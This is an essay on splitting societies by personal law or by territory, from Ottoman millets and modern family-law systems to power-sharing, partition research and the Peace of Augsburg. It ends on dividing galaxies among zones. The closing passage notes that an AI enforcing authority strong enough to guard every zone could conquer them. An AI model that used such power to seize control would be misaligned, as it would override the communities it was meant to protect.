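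Historians have since rejected much of this account, many of them in a collection that Benjamin Braude edited with Bernard Lewis. In the introduction to the abridged edition, *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire* (Braude, 2014), he describes a series of arrangements that varied by time and place. The chief rabbi's authority probably ended at the borders of the capital. The Armenians had no patriarch in Constantinople before the conquest, and many ignored or opposed the one they got. Kenanoglu (2011) goes further and argues that the state was mainly farming out tax collection and that non-Muslims had no legal autonomy. Barkey and Gavrilis (2016) take a middle position in *The Ottoman Millet System*, describing ad hoc bargains with religious leaders that still amounted to a general system of toleration.

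On Braude's account, Christian and Jewish communities had considerable freedom in worship, education, marriage, divorce and inheritance. Their adult men paid a head tax that Muslims did not. According to the historian Bruce Masters, in *The limits of tolerance*, officials often assessed this tax on the whole community, so its leaders had to make up the difference when members avoided paying.

A dispute between two Christians could go to a church court, but any case with a Muslim party went to a Muslim judge, according to Islamic Law Blog's *Country Profile* (2015). Christians and Jews also often chose to take their own disputes to Muslim courts. Kuran (2004) finds in *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities* that they tended to choose Islamic law in commercial matters until the late eighteenth century, and that this led their own courts to imitate Islamic law. The pattern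 may not hold for family matters. *Legal Plurality in Family Law*, a dissertation on seventeenth-century Istanbul, challenges the view that Greek Orthodox couples turned to Muslim courts for divorce because those courts were cheaper and more flexible.

The communities were never equal. By the ninth century, Muslim jurists had settled on a code that barred non-Muslims from building new churches or synagogues, ringing bells, holding religious processions or riding horses, and required them to dress distinctively. A Muslim man could marry a Christian or Jewish woman, but a Christian or Jewish man could not marry a Muslim woman. The wife in a mixed marriage kept her faith but had to raise the children as Muslims. Gara notes in *Interfaith marriage in the early modern Ottoman Empire* that a mixed couple could marry with an Islamic contract registered at a Muslim judge's court. When a case involved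 the laws of two communities, the ruling group's law usually prevailed.

Masters considers most of these rules annoying rather than life-threatening, and officials did not always enforce them. But the ruler could break the terms. For centuries, Ottoman agents took Christian boys from Balkan villages, perhaps one in forty, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and officials. Braude points out that this violated Islamic law. Some recruits rose to the highest offices and helped their families, but a Christian father who wanted to keep his son could not appeal to any court against the sultan.

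### Toleration for groups and not for dissenters

The philosopher Will Kymlicka uses the Ottoman case to distinguish toleration of groups from freedom for individuals. In a reply to him, *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights*, Moshe Halbertal restates the point that Jews, Armenians and Greek Orthodox Christians each had religious autonomy, but none of these communities tolerated dissent among its own members.

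The Ottoman state sometimes helped church leaders suppress dissent. From the late seventeenth century, Ueno writes, the government strengthened the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs to stop Catholic missionaries from converting their followers. Mekhitar of Sivas, an Armenian who founded a Catholic order, had to direct it from abroad because of the Armenian Church's hostility. In 1798 the Greek patriarch of Jerusalem published a tract thanking God for the sultan, who protected the Orthodox faith and occasionally punished Christians who strayed from it. He also warned readers against the new French ideas of liberty.

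Leaving a religious community was also easier for Christians, who could readily convert to Islam, than for Muslims, who risked execution for leaving Islam until the 1840s. Legal separation by religion can therefore leave a dissenter worse off than she would be in a colony with a border, because the authority she would flee to may be the one enforcing her old community's rules.

### Why the Ottoman arrangement broke down

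Foreign governments also offered Christians and Jews protection. After defeating the Ottomans in 1774, Russia claimed a right to protect all the empire's Orthodox Christians. France took an interest in the Catholics, and Britain in the few Protestants and at times the Jews. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Millet System*, such protection was often the first step toward invasion and annexation.

It also gave people access to foreign law. Kuran reports that hundreds of thousands of Christians and Jews obtained European protection, which brought tax concessions and let them do business under Western law, which was developing the tools of modern commerce. Muslims did not have this choice. In 1912 they were 81% of the population but only 15% of the 18,063 traders important enough for official yearbooks to list by name.

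Kuran attributes the gap mainly to the unequal choice of law. Explanations based on Muslim attitudes to trade or interest do not easily account for the timing, since Muslim merchants and lenders had kept pace until the eighteenth century. Kuran accepts that Christians and Jews were also helped by their business contacts in Europe, but he thinks the contacts became valuable because of the law that came with them. A partition that lets only some groups choose their law could produce similar resentment, even if its founders meant the restriction as a privilege.

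Ottoman reformers then tried to make everyone equal. The Edict of Gülhane in 1839 announced the end of discrimination against non-Muslims in public life, as *Brokers of Faith, Brokers of Empire* recounts. Yet the communities also got their first uniform, empire-wide institutions in this era, which means that much of the tidy "millet system" dates from the system's last decades. The government came to see the clergy as a pretext for foreign intervention and tried to control them more closely. Armenian leaders resisted, because equality as individuals threatened the rights they held as a community.

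Nationalism changed how members of these communities saw themselves, and a religious category that had seemed natural for centuries no longer fit. The Ottomans had classed Greeks, Serbs, Bulgarians and Orthodox Arabs together as *Rum*, or Romans. After Greek rebels won an independent kingdom in the 1820s and 1830s, Greek leaders increasingly defined their nation by language and descent from ancient Greece, which left out most other Orthodox peoples. Communities without land or an army of their own depended entirely on the state's willingness to protect them. The Ottoman government instead carried out a genocide of the Armenians during the First World War, and in 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to a compulsory exchange of populations.

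### Choosing a government without moving

In his 1860 article "Panarchy", the Belgian botanist and economist Paul Émile de Puydt proposed that people choose a government as freely as they choose a church. Each town would have an office where residents could register as subjects of a monarchy, a republic or any other government with enough supporters. They could later switch by filling in another form, without leaving home. Each government would tax only its own subjects.

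De Puydt expected governments to settle disputes between their subjects as peaceful neighboring states do, with ordinary courts handling the rest. He also accepted that a district has common interests, which a federal body would manage. This concession is larger than it looks, because a body that can impose an answer when two governments disagree is a government over both. They may disagree, for example, about whether a republican has committed an offense if his factory poisons a monarchist's well.

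The Austrian socialists Karl Renner and Otto Bauer made a narrower proposal for the Habsburg Empire, where Germans, Czechs, Poles and others shared the same cities. In works published from 1899 to 1907, they argued that each citizen should declare a nationality on reaching adulthood. Everyone who chose the same nationality, wherever they lived, would form a public corporation that could run schools and cultural institutions and tax its members to fund them. The state would keep control of defense, the economy and most of the law. Czechs in Vienna could have Czech schools without any change to borders.

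Estonia enacted a version in 1925. Its law let Germans, Russians, Swedes and any other minority of at least 3,000 people elect a cultural council to run their schools and tax its members. People enrolled voluntarily and could withdraw. The Germans and Jews, who were few and scattered, set up councils. The Russians and Swedes lived close together and relied mainly on ordinary local government. The councils worked for about 15 years, until the Soviet Union annexed the country in 1940. Estonia is good evidence that small minorities can run schools this way, but the law never required the majority to tolerate neighbors living under a different criminal code or family law.

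In the 1990s the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger generalized the idea to public services. They proposed functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions, each of which could levy taxes for a single task. A household might belong to one jurisdiction for schools and another for waste disposal, and could vote to change either one or leave it. Some Swiss cantons already have separate school communes. The design makes a bad match less harmful, since a family can leave a school authority it dislikes and keep the same police force. The design works less well for a religious group whose schools, courts and charities form a single way of life, because the group may not want members to choose among them.

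### Whose law governs a marriage

Personal law survives in several former Ottoman and British territories. Lebanon recognizes 18 religious communities and has no civil marriage law. Suppose a Maronite Christian woman wants to marry a Sunni man. If they marry in his religious court and she keeps her faith, Islamic law prevents her from inheriting from him. One of them can convert, or they can marry in Cyprus. Lebanon will recognize the Cypriot marriage, and its civil courts will apply Cypriot law to a divorce, but inheritance will still depend on religion.

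In 2012 Kholoud Sukkarieh and Nidal Darwish tried to marry in Lebanon without a religious authority. She was from a Sunni family and he from a Shiite one, so a Muslim court would have married them. Instead they had their sects removed from the civil register and signed a contract before a notary. Their lawyer relied on a 1936 decree, issued under French rule, which let people who belonged to no recognized community follow civil law. Clerics objected, and the country's most senior Sunni cleric called Muslim politicians who supported civil marriage apostates. The interior minister registered the marriage in April 2013. A later minister refused to register similar marriages, pointing out that couples could marry in Cyprus.

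The couple had found that a person could leave her group's law but had almost no other law to use, because the state had written none for people without a group. Their marriage depended on one minister's reading of an old decree.

Israel also leaves marriage and divorce to religious courts, though it registers marriages performed abroad. Under Jewish law, a divorce is valid only if the husband gives his wife a bill of divorce of his own free will. If he refuses, she cannot remarry, even if a rabbinical court has ordered him to divorce her and jailed him for refusing. Citizens whom the rabbis do not consider Jewish, including many immigrants from the former Soviet Union, cannot marry a Jew in Israel.

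India has separate family laws for Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis, but couples of any religion can instead marry before an official under the Special Marriage Act of 1954. They must give 30 days' public notice, which gives hostile relatives time to find them. The constitution directs the government to work toward a uniform civil code, and the state of Uttarakhand brought one into force in January 2025. The code bans polygamy, gives sons and daughters equal inheritance and requires unmarried couples who live together to register, but it exempts the state's recognized tribes. In February 2025, Gujarat appointed a committee to draft its own code. Supporters of a uniform code stress women's equality, while many Muslims see it as a Hindu majority imposing its own norms.

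Iraq, by contrast, has moved away from a single family code, which it had applied to Sunni and Shiite Muslims since 1959. In January 2025 parliament amended the law to let couples choose Shiite religious rules instead, and in August it approved a code containing them. This choice is an improvement only if both spouses must agree to it. Human Rights Watch reported that the new code lets a husband bring an existing marriage under it without his wife's consent and automatically moves custody of children from mother to father at age seven. A woman who married under the old law could therefore lose custody of her children because her husband switched to the new code.

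### Shachar's proposal to divide a single dispute

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar tries to protect women like her without abolishing religious law. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she argues that giving a group all authority over the family leaves its weaker members unprotected, while giving the state all of it makes them choose between their rights and their culture. She would divide each area of law between the two so that neither controls all of it. In family law, the group could decide who is married and whether the children are members, and the state could decide who gets the property and who must support whom. At defined points, members could also take a matter to the other authority if the first gave them no remedy.

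The Indian case of Shah Bano shows what such a split might do. Her husband divorced her in 1978, when she was in her sixties, and argued that under Muslim law he owed her support for only about three months. In 1985 the Supreme Court ordered him to keep paying under a general law against leaving dependents destitute. Many Muslims protested, partly because the judges had interpreted the Quran for them, and in 1986 parliament passed a law meant to reverse the result. The Supreme Court later read that law as requiring a husband to provide for his former wife's future within the three months. Under Shachar's scheme, Muslim authorities would have decided whether the divorce was valid and the state would have decided the support, so the judges would not have needed to interpret the Quran.

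The parts do not stay separate, however. Suppose a civil court in another country divides a couple's $400,000 equally, but the husband will not grant a Jewish divorce unless his wife gives him $80,000. If she values the freedom to remarry within her faith at more than that, she pays, and he leaves with $280,000 to her $120,000. He has used the religious court's control over marital status to undo the state's division of property. New York has since 1983 withheld a civil divorce from a spouse who brings the case until that spouse removes barriers to the other's remarriage. Shachar wants this kind of pressure, since she hopes that groups will reform when they risk losing members to the other authority. The New York law also shows that someone must oversee the boundary between the two authorities.

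### Sharing the government itself

Groups that live under one state still have to make some decisions together. The political scientist Arend Lijphart used the term consociation for democracies that do this by agreement among the leaders of separate segments. He identified four features. Leaders of all the main segments govern in a *grand coalition*. Each segment has a *mutual veto* over decisions that threaten its vital interests. Under *proportionality*, segments receive seats, public jobs and public money in proportion to their size. Under *segmental autonomy*, each segment runs its own affairs, such as schooling.

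| Country | Shared government and vetoes | Proportionality | What segments run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1917–1960s | Broad coalitions and informal consent | Proportional elections and equal school funding | Schools, unions, newspapers, broadcasters |
| Lebanon, since 1943 | Maronite president, Sunni prime minister, Shiite speaker | Fixed religious quotas | Family law, many schools |
| Northern Ireland, since 1998 | Joint first ministers and cross-community votes | Ministries follow party seats | Largely separate schools |
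| Bosnia, since 1995 | Three-member presidency and ethnic vetoes | Fixed ethnic quotas | Mostly territorial units |

The Netherlands was Lijphart's original example of successful power-sharing. Catholics, Protestants, socialists and liberals led largely separate lives, and in 1917 their leaders settled a long quarrel by funding religious and public schools equally and extending the vote. The system stayed peaceful and faded from the 1960s as people left their churches. But the Dutch had not been close to civil war, so the case is weak evidence about how power-sharing would work among groups that have been killing each other.

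Lebanon's leaders agreed in 1943 to share offices and to give Christians six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims. They based the division on the 1932 census, and no government has dared to hold another. Muslims came to resent the quota as their share of the population grew, and civil war broke out in 1975. Lijphart and his supporters also blame the war on Palestinian fighters and on intervention by Syria and Israel. The agreement that led to peace gave Christians and Muslims half the seats each, again as a fixed quota. Lebanon had no president from October 2022 to January 2025 because the parties could not agree on one.

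In Northern Ireland, about 3,500 people died in three decades of conflict before the 1998 agreement, and far fewer have died since. Yet the shared government has not functioned for more than a third of its existence, because either of the two largest parties can bring it down by withdrawing. Bosnia has not returned to war, but NATO initially sent about 60,000 troops, and a foreign official gained the power to impose laws and dismiss politicians. Neither case shows what the institutions would have achieved without outside guarantors.

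### Whether power-sharing freezes the groups it recognizes

Donald Horowitz, another political scientist, argues that consociation gives leaders no reason to moderate. A politician who needs votes only from her own group can win by accusing her rivals of betraying it. Fixed shares also make group membership permanent, even when people care about it less. In Bosnia, only a Bosniak, a Croat or a Serb may join the presidency. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, won a case against this rule at the European Court of Human Rights in 2009, but Bosnian politicians did not agree on a change. In Northern Ireland, members of the assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other, and "others" count for less in cross-community votes. In 2001 three members of the neutral Alliance Party re-registered as unionists for a vote so that the government could survive.

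Horowitz would instead make politicians seek votes from other groups. Suppose a district has 70 Green voters and 30 Blue ones, and the Greens prefer a hard-liner to a moderate by 38 to 32. If each group elects its own representative, the hard-liner wins the Green seat. If everyone votes together and ranks the candidates, the last-placed candidate drops out and those votes pass to each voter's next choice. The Blue candidate has the fewest first choices, and her 30 supporters prefer the Green moderate, who wins by 62 to 38. But the result depends on the numbers in each district. With 45 Blues and 55 Greens who prefer the hard-liner by 30 to 25, the moderate drops out first and the hard-liner wins. Fiji adopted ranked voting in 1997, partly because of Horowitz's argument, and had a coup three years later. This one case can't establish that another system would have prevented the coup.

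John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary reply that only some power-sharing freezes identities. Corporate consociation, as they call it, reserves posts for named groups, as in Bosnia and Lebanon. A liberal version gives posts to whichever parties win votes, so a new movement can gain power without permission from the old ones. Northern Ireland allocates most ministries this way, and the Alliance Party has held some. The Dutch experience supports their argument, since no law assigned people to a segment and the segments were able to dissolve. The liberal version is especially suitable for a partition by idealized values, because reflection may change which groups exist.

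Studies of many wars give power-sharing moderate support. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended by negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and found that peace was more likely to last when the settlement shared more kinds of power (political, military, territorial and economic). Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson studied whether the parties to later agreements kept their promises. Carrying out military and territorial provisions was associated with lasting peace, but sharing government posts was not. They suggest that leaders give up little by sharing posts, so doing it is weak evidence that they mean to keep the peace. In 2016 Scott Gates and colleagues found the clearest benefit from measures that limit what any government can do to people, such as independent courts and protection for religious practice.

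Governments do not adopt these institutions at random. The studies may overstate the benefit if governments share power mainly when both sides are tired of fighting, since peace might have lasted anyway, or understate it if they do so mainly in the hardest conflicts. The findings still give some reason to spend more effort on courts and protections that bind whoever governs than on dividing up ministries.

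### What can follow the person and what must follow the place

A rule can depend on which group people belong to rather than where they live when neighbors can follow different rules without defeating the purpose of either. One family can fast on Friday while another fasts on Saturday, but both must drive on the same side of the road.

| Matter | Can it differ between neighbors? | What still needs a common rule |
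|---|---|---|
| Worship, diet and dress | Yes | Protection from force |
| Schools and cultural services | Yes, with taxes on members | Minimum education and fair public funding |
| Forming and ending a marriage | Yes, if a civil option exists | Age, consent and mixed couples |
| Family property, support and custody | In part, by agreement | A minimum for spouses and children |
| Contracts and injuries between groups | Only if both parties choose the same law | A court for those who do not |
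| Violence, pollution, disease, roads and defense | No | Nearly everything |

Some matters concern both a community's own members and outsiders. A Jewish shopkeeper can close on the Sabbath under his own community's rule, but closing the street affects everyone who uses it. Ringing bells or broadcasting a call to prayer also affects people outside the group. The Ottomans resolved this difficulty by giving Muslims precedence in public space.

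Leaving a group is easier when law is divided by person than when land is divided. But neighbors trade, marry and injure one another far more often than people in distant zones do, so they need more shared law and a fairer way of making it. Personal law also helps people with strong nosy preferences least, because they would have to live beside the conduct they condemn.

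## Whether dividing territory has kept the peace

Groups that cannot live under shared institutions can draw a border between themselves. German princes did this over religion in 1555, and their treaty is the closest precedent for dividing territory by values. Since 1945, governments and rebels have divided countries after civil wars, and political scientists disagree about whether those divisions prevented further fighting.

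### The Peace of Augsburg

The Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of several hundred territories in and around present-day Germany. After decades of conflict between Catholics and Lutherans, its leaders agreed at Augsburg that each secular prince could choose either religion for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave with their families, though serfs had to pay their lords first. The agreement divided territory and let people leave, but each territory followed its ruler's values even if its residents didn't share them.

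The treaty covered only Catholicism and Lutheranism. Calvinism, another branch of Protestantism, had few German followers in 1555, but within a decade the ruler of the Palatinate, on the Rhine, had adopted it. His son restored Lutheranism in 1576, and the next government brought Calvinism back in 1583. Each change put pressure on the same subjects to conform or leave.

The treaty was also unclear about land that belonged to the Catholic Church. Bishops and abbots governed large territories, and one clause required any who became Protestant to give up his office, so that the territory stayed Catholic. Lutherans never accepted this clause. Ferdinand, who negotiated for his brother, Emperor Charles V, promised them that knights and towns in church territories could remain Lutheran if they already were. But he left this promise out of the treaty, and Catholics later denied that it bound them.

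In 1582 the Archbishop of Cologne converted to Protestantism and tried to keep his territory. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the others were already Protestant, so the Peace of Augsburg had left the Empire's balance of power dependent on his religion. His conversion threatened to give Protestants a majority, and Bavarian and Spanish troops helped drive him out in a five-year war.

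Imperial courts and the assembly were supposed to settle such disputes, but each side came to see them as tools of the other. In 1607 the Duke of Bavaria occupied Donauwörth, a mostly Lutheran city where residents had attacked a Catholic procession. Protestant princes formed a military alliance the next year, and Catholic princes formed one in 1609. Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic king in 1618. The rebellion began the Thirty Years' War, which killed between 4.5 and 8 million people.

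The gaps in the Augsburg treaty help explain why the Bohemian revolt spread, since rival alliances already existed and neither side trusted the courts. They did not cause the revolt, because Bohemia had its own religious agreement. The treaty had still spared most of the Empire a general religious war for about 60 years.

### What Westphalia changed

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. It recognized Calvinism and, in most of the Empire, based religious rights on what had existed in 1624 rather than on the ruler's choice. Church lands returned to whichever side had held them at the start of that year, and people who had worshipped publicly during it could continue. A Lutheran congregation in a Catholic prince's town could therefore stay, and a prince who converted could no longer make his subjects follow him.

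People without this protection could generally worship at home. A ruler who refused to tolerate them had to give them several years to leave. In the imperial assembly, Catholics and Protestants now met separately on religious questions and had to reach an agreement, so neither side could outvote the other. Both sides wanted Osnabrück, so the negotiators agreed that Catholic and Lutheran bishops would take turns governing it.

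The year was a compromise. Protestants had wanted 1618, before the Catholic victories of the war, and Catholics had wanted a later year, after those victories. A fixed year gave everyone less reason to fight over a ruler's conversion, but it tied people's rights to what an earlier generation had believed. In a partition by idealized values, a similar rule would protect existing minorities but not people who changed their minds later.

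The rule also needed someone to enforce it. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled more than 20,000 Protestants and gave those without property about a week to leave. Protestant states protested but did not stop him, so the right to remain failed. The right to leave worked only because the King in Prussia wanted settlers and offered the exiles land, which allowed most of them to survive as a community.

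### Whether separating enemies ends civil wars

Modern research on partition mostly concerns ethnic groups. In 1996 the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued that once such groups have fought a civil war, peace requires separating them into defensible and mostly homogeneous regions. He relied on the security dilemma, in which one side tries to protect itself but appears to be preparing an attack. Suppose two neighboring villages arm themselves only for defense. Neither can be sure of the other's intentions, and whichever attacks first has the advantage, so both have a reason to attack. Moving the groups apart would remove that reason.

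Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, tested this idea on 125 civil wars since 1944. He counted 21 partitions, including those whose new borders other countries didn't recognize. Within two years, war had resumed after 5 of the 21 partitions (24%) and after 27 of the 104 other wars (26%). The 27 include eight wars that had never stopped, and excluding them gives 19 of 96 (20%). Either way, he found no statistically significant difference after two, five or ten years.

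Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, used an updated version of his data and reached the opposite conclusion. They expected partition to help only where groups were fighting over whether to have separate states, so they selected 72 such wars between 1945 and 2002. They also distinguished four outcomes that earlier researchers had often combined.

| Outcome | Who governs the disputed region | Violence resumed within two years |
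|---|---|---|
| Partition | A new, internationally recognized state | 14% |
| De facto separation | The rebels, without an agreed status | 50% |
| Unitary state | The central government | 63% |
| Autonomy | A regional government under the central one | 67% |

According to Chapman and Roeder, a recognized border leaves the two sides few decisions to make together, and the old state gradually gives up its claim to the lost territory. Under autonomy, regional leaders can use schools and public money to build support for independence while the central government still claims authority over them. But only seven of the wars they studied ended in partition, so the 14% failure rate reflects a single case, Palestine.

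### How the results depend on coding

With so few cases, a decision about one war can change the result. In *What's in a Line?*, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009) reproduced Chapman and Roeder's main finding exactly, then varied the analytical choices behind it.

One of these choices concerned Croatia, which won independence from Yugoslavia in a war that began in 1991 and then fought Serbs in the Krajina region who wanted to secede. Chapman and Roeder recorded a partition only after the second war, which was followed by peace. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl recorded it after the first, so the second war counted as a failure of partition. This change raised the failure rate from one in seven to two in seven, cut the estimated effect of partition by 44%, and left that effect barely significant.

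They also questioned which wars belonged in the comparison. They classed only 39 of the 72 as wars about self-determination, and among those 39 the effect was no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant when they counted only a return to full civil war, excluding lesser violence.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl then compiled their own list of 145 civil wars, with 12 clear partitions and 10 doubtful ones. They found no reliable effect of partition on whether war returned. Higher incomes and faster economic growth predicted peace better. Unlike many researchers, they counted a new war between different groups as a recurrence. This makes sense if partition is supposed to bring peace to a whole society, but it sets a higher standard than keeping two particular enemies apart. They accept that the question remains open.

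Partition may also work only under certain conditions. Johnson (2010), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, argues that it can prevent renewed violence, and stresses statehood, where the groups live and the balance of power after the war. Cyprus shows why outside power matters. Fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots largely stopped after 1967, although the island was only partly divided. In 1974, officers from Greece staged a coup and Turkey invaded, leaving the island fully divided. There has been no war since, but Turkey's much stronger army may explain this as much as the border does.

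### The selection problem

Governments do not choose these settlements at random, and better coding would not fix this problem, which also affects the studies of power-sharing. In Chapman and Roeder's data, partition followed only wars with extreme loss of life.

Partition can appear to make war more likely even when it prevents wars, if governments use it only after the worst ones. Suppose 20 terrible wars and 20 milder ones end. Without partition, 60% of the terrible wars and 20% of the milder ones would resume. Partition would reduce the rate for terrible wars to 40%, but governments use it after only ten of them and after none of the milder wars. Four of the ten partitioned wars resume, which is 40%. Among the other 30 wars, six terrible ones and four milder ones resume, which is 33%. Without partition, six of the ten partitioned wars would have resumed, so partition prevented two.

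The bias can also make partition look more effective than it is. A government may accept partition because the rebels have already won, or because foreign troops are ready to guard the border. In Chapman and Roeder's data, peacekeepers were present after 71% of partitions but only 33% of wars that ended in a unitary state. Researchers can adjust for deaths, income and peacekeeping, but they have almost no partitions after mild wars for comparison. They also cannot measure everything that made leaders choose partition.

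### Autonomy before and after violence

Chapman and Roeder's poor results for autonomy come only from countries that had just had a civil war. *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) covers ethnic groups around the world since the Second World War, including groups that had never rebelled. Regional self-government significantly reduced the risk of conflict where there had been none before. After a conflict, it could still help if the group also shared power in the central government. The findings are compatible if governments often grant autonomy too late, when neither side believes the other will respect it.

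*The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time?* (Juon and Bochsler, 2023) found that groups with autonomy were more likely to mobilize during changes of regime, when the central government is weak or uncertain. Governments often responded with concessions, but violence tended to escalate when they made none.

Autonomy may also end a region's fight with the capital but increase violence among the region's own residents. *Territorial Autonomy and the Tradeoff between Civil and Communal Violence* argues that a regional government gives local groups something new to fight over, which is control of that government and its money. An inclusive central government can reduce this risk. This supports having a framework authority that protects minorities inside zones as well as the borders between them.

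### The partition of India

Britain's partition of India in August 1947 shows how much suffering separation itself can cause. The lawyer Cyril Radcliffe had about five weeks to draw the borders between India and Pakistan through Punjab and Bengal. Officials announced the borders two days after independence, so many people did not know at first which country they lived in.

When India was partitioned in 1947, Muslims made up a little over half of Punjab's population and lived among Hindus and Sikhs, so any border would have left millions of people as religious minorities. Armed gangs massacred villagers and trainloads of refugees. Between 12 and 15 million people moved, and estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to 2 million. Violence had begun before partition, and nobody can say how many people would have died if India had stayed undivided.

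Even movement on this scale did not produce homogeneous states. About 35 million Muslims remained in India, and more than a fifth of the people in East Pakistan were Hindu. The border also divided the Sikhs' homeland and left their founder's birthplace in Pakistan. Refugees created new minorities where they settled. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl describe how Bengali refugees displaced tribal people in northeastern India, which contributed to insurgencies there. Although most people in both parts of Pakistan were Muslim, East Pakistan fought a war for independence in 1971 and became Bangladesh.

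India and Pakistan have fought several wars and still dispute Kashmir. Yet Chapman and Roeder's measure counts the partition of India as a success, because they date the end of the civil war to 1948 and violence did not resume within two years. The measure counts the killings of 1947 as part of the war that partition ended, not as harm caused by partition. Anyone deciding whether to divide a population would need to take those killings into account.

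### What applies to a voluntary division over values

The tests of whether civil war returns leave out peaceful partitions, such as the division of Czechoslovakia in 1993, because they had no earlier war that could recur. Peaceful partitions are more like the voluntary division that Nozick or Alexander had in mind. Chapman and Roeder included them in a wider comparison of new states. Among states that were free of ethnic violence when they became independent between 1955 and 2002, ethnic war or genocide later broke out in 20% of those created by partition and 22% of the others. But countries that separate peacefully may have had little to fight about, so their remaining at peace does not show that the border prevented a war.

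Unclear boundaries would be dangerous even in a voluntary division. Eritrea had separated from Ethiopia by agreement, yet the two countries fought a war over their border from 1998 to 2000. In the similar disputes over church lands, both sides accepted the principle of division but disagreed about who owned particular places. Zones in space would need rules for anything that moved between them, including stars and galaxies.

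People could also become minorities even if no border moved. Even if everyone chose their first zone freely, their children might disagree with it, and a change of leadership could turn loyal residents into dissenters, as it did in the Palatinate. Westphalia offered some of these people protection where they lived. If they had only the right to leave, they would bear the whole burden of a change they had not chosen.

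The balance of power can shift too. The princes could not accept a Protestant Cologne, partly because of the electoral vote that came with it. A group that grows stronger has a reason to break an agreement it made when it was weak. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Studies that follow a peace for two years provide little evidence about this danger, and a division of galaxies would have to last far longer.

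Letting zones redraw borders case by case might encourage more attempts to redraw them. Fearon (2004) argues in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* that since the 1950s, major powers have mostly refrained from changing borders by force because each expects others to do the same if it does. He thinks using partition whenever a civil war seems to call for it would weaken this restraint. This is another reason for a partition to set rules in advance for splitting a zone.

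Groups dividing space may struggle less over scarce land than farmers in Punjab did. If their wants are modest, each group could have more space than it could use, and much of the violence that followed earlier partitions might not recur. Abundance would not help groups that want the same holy site, or groups with linear views, which would still gain from taking each other's galaxies.

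## Enforcing a division over the long run with advanced AI and in space

A division of galaxies would have to survive changes in power far greater than those that upset the Peace of Augsburg. Nobody has fought a war between star systems or signed a treaty that machines enforce, so arguments about both rest on theory and known physics.

### Why a growing zone cannot promise to respect the border

War destroys resources, so two sides would usually do better to agree on roughly the division they expect fighting to produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. He thought the lack of a higher authority to stop them was not enough to explain it. One of his explanations is that each side knows its own strength and has a reason to exaggerate it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly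 promise not to use its strength later. He gave less weight to the possibility that some things cannot be divided, though the dispute over the Temple Mount suggests this could matter more in a partition by values.

Suppose two zones, North and South, share resources that yield 100 units a century, of which North gets 70. Both look two centuries ahead. North would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but South is growing, so North's chance will fall to 30% in the second century. The winner would take all the resources, but the war would permanently destroy 5% of them.

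If both zones kept the present border, North would get 140 units over the two centuries and South 60. If North attacks now, it can expect 70% of the remaining 190 units, or 133, and South can expect 57, so both would rather keep the border. But in the second century South could expect 66.5 units from a war, so it will no longer settle for 30. It will offer North only the 28.5 units that North could expect from fighting. Even if South compensated North in advance with all 100 units of the first century, North would end up with 128.5, less than the 133 it can expect from attacking now.

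*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising side would like to give a guarantee and the declining side would like to accept it. The table shows how the result changes with the odds and the damage a war does. The first number in each cell is the most North could get from peace, and the second is what it expects from attacking now.

| North's chance of winning in the second century | War destroys 5% | War destroys 20% |
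|---|---|---|
| 50% | Peace is possible (147.5, 133) | Peace is possible (140, 112) |
| 30% | North attacks (128.5, 133) | Peace is possible (124, 112) |
| 10% | North attacks (109.5, 133) | North attacks (108, 112) |

Peace is easier to keep when power shifts slowly and war is very destructive. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in wars to stop a rival's rise, in attacks made to gain a first-strike advantage, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. The planet Mercury would be one such thing, because whoever turned it into solar collectors would gain the power to demand much more.

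A partition lets each zone grow at its own rate. If two zones start equal but save different amounts, so that one grows by 1% a year and the other by 2%, the second will be 2.7 times as large after a century and about 138 times as large after five centuries. A zone of digital minds that copy themselves could pull ahead much sooner, as could a zone that settles empty galaxies while its neighbor does not. Even if the faster-growing zone intends no harm, its neighbor may worry about what it will want later. Growth inside a fixed territory must eventually stop, however, so the danger should be greatest while zones are still expanding.

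People traveling close to the speed of light would see their rivals grow especially fast. According to *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), a crew approaching Earth with time on their ship slowed about ten-thousandfold would see the whole history of our civilization pass in less than a year. They would have a strong motive to hide, or to destroy possible rivals early.

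### A guard strong enough to become a ruler

North would not need to trust South if a framework authority reliably punished aggression. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes justified the state this way. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, the philosopher Émile Torres considers a cosmic version of Hobbes's state, but doubts that it could keep order when help would have to cross interstellar distances. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reports that Torres also concluded that "every second of delayed colonization" of space is immensely desirable. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this Hobbesian picture is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

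An AI authority could avoid the delay by keeping a copy of itself, with its own forces, in every zone. But an authority that can protect the zones can also threaten them. Suppose there are ten equal zones and the authority must be able to defeat any three that attack together. Whoever controlled the authority could then easily conquer any one zone, even in violation of the charter, and could go on to take the rest if they failed to unite.

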